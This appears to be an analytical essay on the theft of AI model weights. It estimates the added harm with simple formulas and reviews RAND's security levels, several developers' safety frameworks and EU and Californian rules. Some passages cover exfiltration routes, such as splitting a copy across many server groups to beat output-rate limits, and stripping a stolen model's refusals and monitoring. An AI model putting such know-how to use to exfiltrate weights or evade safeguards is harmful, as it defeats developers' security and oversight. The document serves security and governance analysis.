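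### How many uses

Stolen records limit the number of possible victims. Vastaamo's hacker had about 33,000 patients to threaten and could not add more. Saturation and a shortage of money mules lower that limit further.

A stolen model comes with no list of victims. The number of times it can be used is roughly the thief's computing budget divided by the cost of one use, so $1 million would buy nearly 6,000 attempts at $168 each. A thief would also have a reason to attack many targets at once, because rented servers cost the same whether they are busy or idle. On the assumptions above, a single 15.4-hour attack would cost about $1,230 in rent, far more than OpenAI's customers pay. Running eight attacks at once would bring the cost of each below what those customers pay, and running 48 would bring it to about $26, provided that sharing the servers did not slow the attacks much.

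The best objection is that the parts of the criminal business other than hacking don't grow with computing power. If a gang can negotiate only 50 ransoms a month, a model that lets it break into 1,000 companies instead of 50 won't increase the number it collects. The people in Mexico and Ethiopia who broke into many organisations with AI but struggled to make money from it had this problem. On this view, extortion has a bottleneck like the shortage of mules, and a better hacking model does little to relieve it.

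The objection is right about the criminals' income, but the harm can be much larger than that income. WannaCry's victims, for example, lost far more than its makers collected. If the gang encrypts files at all 1,000 companies, 950 of them have to rebuild their systems even though the gang earns nothing from them. The objection also doesn't apply to a state that wants information or disruption, because such a state doesn't need anyone to pay.

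Recent British evidence is mixed on how much harm stolen weights would add. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It mentions automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. The software made attackers faster and more persistent, at lower cost, and harm from stolen weights would grow in the same way with computing power. But the NCSC also stressed that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. If attackers can succeed with old weaknesses and free models, stealing a frontier model adds little.

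Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that Britain faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen the exploitation of flaws rise as much as their discovery. Both statements can be true, since criminals could be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The number of attacks involving AI is therefore a poor measure of the harm AI added.

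### How long the advantage lasts

Stolen personal data can stay useful for a very long time, because a birth date never changes. A stolen model loses its advantage as soon as something as good is free. Let *u* be the harm per month that the model adds at the start, beyond what the thief could do with open models. Suppose that open models catch up steadily and that the advantage reaches zero after *L* months. In month *t* the added harm is *u*(1 − *t* ÷ *L*). On a graph, this is a straight line that falls from *u* to zero, and the total is the area of the triangle below it:

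**added harm = uL ÷ 2**

Open models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability and up to seven in hacking. If the harm added by a stolen model falls steadily to zero as open models catch up, the total is 1.5 times the initial monthly harm for a three-month lag and 3.5 times for a seven-month lag. A model that at first adds $10 million of harm a month would therefore add $15 million or $35 million in total.

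A thief who needs time to get the model running loses the most valuable part. With a delay of *d* months, what remains is a smaller triangle:

**added harm = u(L − d)² ÷ 2L**

A delay of one month reduces the total harm from 1.5*u* to 0.67*u* if the lead is three months, and from 3.5*u* to about 2.6*u* if it is seven. With the shorter lead, a thief who spends that month on hardware and missing code does less than half as much harm.

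The lead can be even shorter. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, about seven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, though it did not release the weights until 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model had overtaken Astra on a general index of ability. A lead of seven weeks gives only 0.8*u*.

However, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it can hack. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from parts of its training, and the model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, according to Maier. An open model may therefore catch up on a general index even though its developer has deliberately weakened it at the task the thief cares about.

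Another reason to think that *uL* ÷ 2 is too low is that the most valuable model to steal is one that nobody can buy yet. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. A thief inside OpenAI that month could have taken a model that later solved Zero Energy, while the public had one that failed it. If a thief takes a model two months before its release, and open models match it seven months after the release, *L* is nine and the total is 4.5*u*. The starting advantage *u* would also be larger.

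Open models also improve unevenly, only when somebody releases a better one. If a thief keeps the whole advantage until an open model matches the stolen one, the added harm is *uL*, twice what the formula gives.

The thief can also improve the copy. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further rather than starting from scratch. According to 问舟, K3 scored 0.9 per cent above the average model in a ranking based on real users' sessions, and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 per cent above it three months later. A rival company that stole a frontier model could do the same, and *L* would grow with every improvement. Very few thieves could do this, because it takes a team that can train large models. Such a team already has a decent model of its own, which puts it in a similar position to the East German industries closest to the Western level.

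Finally, some of the harm outlasts the thief's lead over open models. A thief with a three-month lead could use the model to search for flaws in common software and keep them secret. If outsiders found these flaws only as fast as they found those in RAND's stockpile, a thief with 20 flaws would still have about 19 after a year, long after open models had caught up. The rate is surely higher now, because defenders can run the new open models on the same software. But a spy would still have any documents copied during those three months, and a hidden way into a company's network works until someone finds it. A more complete formula would add a term for this lasting harm, which might be most of the total if the thief is a state.

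The evidence on how fast a stolen model's advantage fades is better for fraud and ordinary break-ins than for espionage. A criminal who uses a stolen model to write malware needs it to outperform the models other criminals can download that month, whereas a spy needs to succeed only once against each target.

### What the owner can still do

After a theft of records, the victim company can reset passwords and warn the people whose records were stolen, and banks can replace cards and reverse payments. After a theft of weights, the developer can't change the stolen copy, and it doesn't know whom to warn because the thief could use the model against anyone. Meta, for instance, could not remove LLaMA from the disks of people who had downloaded it.

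Stolen weights differ less from stolen records than they seem to, because only some records can be replaced. Nobody can issue a new birth date or make a stranger forget what Vastaamo's patients told their therapists. Therapy notes may do harm for the rest of a patient's life, whereas weights go out of date, and few people in 2026 would bother to run the LLaMA model that leaked in 2023. But in the months after a theft, when the stolen model is most useful, its owner has no equivalent of a password reset to make the copy useless.

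A hidden mark can help to trace a leaked copy, as Mistral's did with Miqu. A developer can make small changes to each customer's copy, or train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question and then put that question to any suspicious online service. Marking deters people with authorised access, who know that a leaked copy may be traced to them, and it helps to establish ownership in court. It does nothing about a thief who keeps the model private, because outsiders cannot test it, and further training or blending with other models may remove the mark.

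The law most affects people with something to lose. A business that sells access to a stolen model risks a lawsuit, and so does a cloud company that keeps hosting one after a warning. Criminals may eventually go to prison, though Kivimäki's case took more than seven years and the police are now looking for him. Against a state, the law can do little more than assign blame, as in the Equifax case. Pressure on chip rental companies could still help. Developers could give them a digital fingerprint of each stolen file to look for on their machines, although a thief could avoid an exact match by changing the weights slightly.

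The most useful remedy is probably the model itself, which the developer still has. The developer can use it to search software for the flaws that the thief is likely to find, and report them to the software's makers. It has a large advantage in this search because it usually has far more computing power than the thief. Defenders already use models to find flaws on a large scale. Horne pointed out that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

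Patching is slow, however. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server loses some time, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose patients' records. Chismon expects attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

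The developer also has to know about the theft. Fireworks took a month to learn that intruders had reached its customers' models. If a developer took that long to notice the theft of a model with a three-month lead, a thief who started at once would already have done 56 per cent of the harm under the simple formula. Early warning is worth more for weights than for a birth date, which will be just as useful to a criminal a year later. A developer may still hesitate to announce a theft, because the news would hurt its business and might prompt other criminals to look for a copy. It could first tell governments and the makers of important software in confidence, though the PHP case shows how quickly such secrets get out.

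### Many small losses or one very large one

Harm from stolen records is spread over many people, most of whom lose little. If a large breach leads to 1 million cases of fraud with an average loss of $300, the total loss is $300 million. A few victims lose their savings, but the total is fairly predictable because each case of fraud has little effect on the others.

Harm from a stolen model would be less predictable, because the uses are connected. The same copy can find the same flaw in thousands of companies, or one user can cause a disaster. Suppose a theft has a 97 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm and a 3 per cent chance of causing $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya. The expected harm is

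**0.97 × $10 million + 0.03 × $10 billion ≈ $310 million**

or about the same as for the breach. But experience would give a very different impression. After ten such thefts, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) that none has been a disaster. The total loss would be $100 million, and anyone who took the average would conclude that stealing weights does a thirtieth of the harm of stealing records.

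The main disagreement is over whether the disaster is a real possibility. No leaked or stolen model is known to have caused one. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is likely to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing what they want. Most groups want money or information, and a gang that shuts down a country's hospitals attracts more police attention than it can handle. Models without safeguards have been publicly available for years, and the worst documented harm, sexual images, is serious but has come from a very large number of separate acts.

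On the other side, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. A disaster of this kind would not require many people to use the model. A thief would have the model without the monitoring and could undo its refusals. WannaCry and NotPetya show that a leaked tool can contribute to losses in the billions when a state's hackers use it, even though most leaked tools led to little harm. This evidence makes a chance well above zero plausible, but doesn't establish how far above. If the chance of the $10 billion disaster is 0.3 per cent instead of 3, the expected harm falls to about $40 million, and the stolen records are the worse loss.

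## How security rules for AI developers reason about weight theft

A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its weights, so it has to take most of its measures against theft beforehand. Strong protection is expensive, and developers do not give it to every model. They decide how much protection a model needs by asking who would want it, what those people could do with it and how good they are at stealing. Past leaks provide a partial check on the answers.

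### RAND's five levels

Google and Anthropic borrow their scale from RAND, which matched each of five categories of attacker with a security level that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| 2 | Lone professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored; outside security reviews |
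| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely separate network, eight layers |

RAND defines each level by its result and separately lists the measures that should achieve it. A company could therefore adopt every measure on the level 3 list and still lose its weights to a gang. RAND offers the lists as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard. It also warns that strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. For example, guarding a data centre does not protect a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

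The level 4 limit on outgoing data shows how much the higher levels could achieve. A language model's normal output is text, at about four bytes a token. Servers that together produce 10,000 tokens a second need to send out only about 40 kilobytes a second. Suppose the hardware allows them 50. A thief who wanted a 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3 in its compressed form, would need

**1.4 trillion bytes ÷ 50,000 bytes a second = 28 million seconds, or about 324 days**

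By then, open models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. But a thief who controlled ten such groups of servers could finish in about a month. A model that also produces video would need a much looser limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would hurt legitimate users without stopping thieves.

### What the levels are based on

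RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six who worked in government national security. The experts scored how feasible each method of theft was for each type of attacker, and RAND put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. If a method scored 1 for lone professionals and 2 for criminal gangs, for example, the defence against it went into level 3, the level for criminal gangs. RAND then adjusted the lists after further rounds of comment from the experts.

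RAND's security levels reflect expert judgement, as it had no trial in which companies at different levels faced the same attackers. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and differed over details of level 3. On the two highest levels, some thought the level 3 measures would already keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

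The scores also predate AI agents that can break into a simulated company network unaided, so gangs may now be able to use methods that RAND considered out of their reach in 2024.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind (2025) first tied security levels to its models' abilities in February 2025. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a series of thresholds and recommends a security level for each. Each threshold is the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm if nobody added safeguards.

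| What the model can do | Level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyber attacks | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm would build up more slowly, and society could defend itself |
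| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models |
| Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater abilities |

Google's own "2+" level adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's level 2. These include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response.

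Google's recommendation for weapons is lower than the potential harm alone would suggest, because Google also considers who could steal and use such a model. It accepts that a leak "could be highly damaging", because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it argues that a state that already has weapons scientists would gain little from a model that teaches the basics. It also argues that the people who would gain most have few resources, so they are less able to steal the model. This is the reverse of the earlier example of criminals and state agencies, where the best thieves were also the most likely users.

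By the same reasoning, models that can speed up AI research should need a very high level of security. They would be most useful to rival developers and states with plenty of computing power, and states are the most capable thieves. Yet RAND did not design level 3 to stop states. Google justifies level 3 by arguing that the speed-up would come from a whole system of models and working methods, so the weights alone would be worth less. That is plausible, but a rival developer would already have much of the know-how that other thieves lack.

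Google does not firmly commit to any of these levels. It can accept a lower one if, for example, that level matches the protection other companies give similar models, or if Google decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also says its recommendations will have limited value unless the whole field adopts them.

### Weapons know-how at second hand

Google's reason for the weapons level covers only theft by the weak attackers themselves. They could also get the model from somebody more capable:

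**chance that weak attackers get the model ≈ chance that they steal it + chance that a stronger attacker steals it × chance that it then reaches them**

Suppose, using invented figures, that weak attackers have a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a year, stronger attackers have a 10 per cent chance, and one in five copies stolen by the stronger attackers spreads further. The total risk is 1 + 10 × 0.2, or 3 per cent. Two thirds of it comes from thefts by the stronger attackers, including states that level 2+ is not meant to stop. Even if only one in ten of those copies spread, the total would be double the risk from weak attackers alone.

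Weak actors do get powerful tools second-hand. EternalBlue, LockBit's builder and the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan sold all reached people who had neither made nor stolen them. But these cases are known because the material spread. The thieves who took FireEye's tools and the US government's personnel files seem to have kept them, as an intelligence service normally would. A stolen copy is therefore probably less likely to spread when the thief is a state than when it is a criminal who needs money or an employee with a grudge.

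Khan took 13 years to find a foreign customer. A stolen AI model would be obsolete long before then, but its knowledge of weapons might still be useful. If publishers removed such knowledge from open models, the stolen model could remain the best available guide to making a pathogen long after open models had surpassed it at everything else.

The argument that would-be terrorists are poor thieves is a good reason to expect few direct thefts by them, but a weaker reason to stop at security level 2+.

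### Whether defences catch up

In its rules on hacking, Google concedes that states might want to steal the model, and relies on society to adapt. Such adaptation can work, as when chip cards sharply reduced counterfeit fraud in American shops. But after Britain completed its switch to chip cards in 2006, almost a decade before the American switch, criminals moved online.

Patching is faster but less complete, as WannaCry and the PHP flaws showed. Well-run organisations could fix a good deal in the three to seven months before open models caught up with a stolen one, but those that patch late or never would remain exposed.

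Google hopes that AI will make defence faster. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview did help defenders, but a thief would not give them a head start. Google refers to adaptation "as a response to exfiltration", which requires somebody to have noticed the theft. That can take weeks, as it did at Fireworks AI, and an intelligence service would try to keep the theft secret. Adaptation is a reasonable response to a model posted on 4chan, but it does much less against a state that uses its copy quietly, which is also the attacker that level 2+ is least likely to keep out.

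### Anthropic and OpenAI

Until early 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing if it could not protect a model adequately. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version, describes a standard called ASL-3, which was meant to stop weight theft by attackers other than states. It applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, explains that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause and turned RAND's level 4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, but did not lower any existing protection.

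Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. Anthropic recommends security of roughly level 4 for every developer whose model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon on the scale of Covid-19 or worse. For its own models with that ability, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends roughly level 4 for models that can automate AI research, and its own plan for those models includes research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers. Unlike Google's framework, the policy has no separate threshold for hacking.

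Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its competitors have strong protections and its own are worse.

Anthropic also explained why, in May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to cover sophisticated insiders. Its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. The LLaMA leak is a counterexample to part of this reasoning, since one person with a copy was enough to give the model to everybody. The argument also weakens as safeguards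 improve. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent for such a jailbreak and 3 per cent for a theft that leads to a public leak, theft is a minor concern, but it becomes the likelier route if better safeguards cut the chance of a jailbreak to 2 per cent.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The development requirement matters for theft because a thief could take an unreleased model.

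In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit European and Californian law. It kept the older document as the foundation, but by August it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite followed both the company's warning about Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face.

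### An outside assessment

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

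The median score for risk treatment, the part of the assessment that includes protection against theft, was 21 per cent. The assessment found that phrases such as "as appropriate" often left companies free to decide later what they would do. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated figure for acceptable risk, outsiders cannot tell whether level 2+ is enough for a given model.

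Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Google's option of matching the protection that others give similar models creates that danger. If every company used it, all of them could stay at level 2 and justify doing so by citing the others.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with excellent security but a vague document would score poorly. They also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks.

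### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires each signatory to name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others the company expects. The code's security measures include encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every place that holds them. A signatory must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

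The code exempts a model from these security rules if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption officially adopts the idea of marginal harm, and it is sensible for most purposes. But a model can be worse than the best downloadable model overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. They must report weight theft under the law only if it results in death or injury, a condition that the state's 2002 law on stolen records does not have.

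The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord's effect on weight security will depend largely on whether those standards cover it.

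### The price of very high security

Google rejects higher security levels for models capable of hacking or manipulation because they would hinder innovation. RAND expects its security level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. Researchers who need to examine a model's weights would have to use restricted tools, and some would lose access altogether. If this slowed a developer's research by a tenth, the developer would fall about five weeks behind each year, and its lead over open models may be only three months.

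One company's security effort does little to reduce the overall risk of theft if its rivals don't match it. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, the total falls only to 35 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to 5 per cent. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to make level 4 an industry-wide recommendation. The argument is weakest when one developer is well ahead, because a thief who wants the best model can steal it only from that developer.

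The value of wide access is a stronger argument against withholding a model from the public than against protecting its weights. A hospital can use a hosted model however well the developer protects the weights. Security does conflict with access for organisations that must run a model on their own machines, because their data is confidential or because a hosted model's filters would block their work, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators. These organisations need their own copy of a model, and if its weights are secret, each copy is another place from which a thief could take them.

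RAND argues that carefully built tools can let staff do most of their work without being able to copy the weights. This would reduce the productivity lost to security restrictions but not eliminate it.

Whether level 4 justifies the remaining burden depends on how much harm a theft could do. If it cuts one developer's yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 2, and a theft does $310 million of expected harm, as in the earlier example that included a small chance of another NotPetya, the extra security prevents about $25 million of expected harm a year. That would hardly justify slowing down a company with billions in revenue. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a theft also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a similar pandemic, its expected harm rises by $16 billion, and the extra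 security prevents about $1.3 billion of expected harm a year in total. The case for level 4 therefore depends largely on a small probability that nobody has been able to measure.

Waiting for a better estimate is also risky. Some measures in the highest security levels involve rebuilding data centres and could take years. A developer that starts only when it has a model dangerous enough to need these measures will have to hold that model without them until the work is finished.
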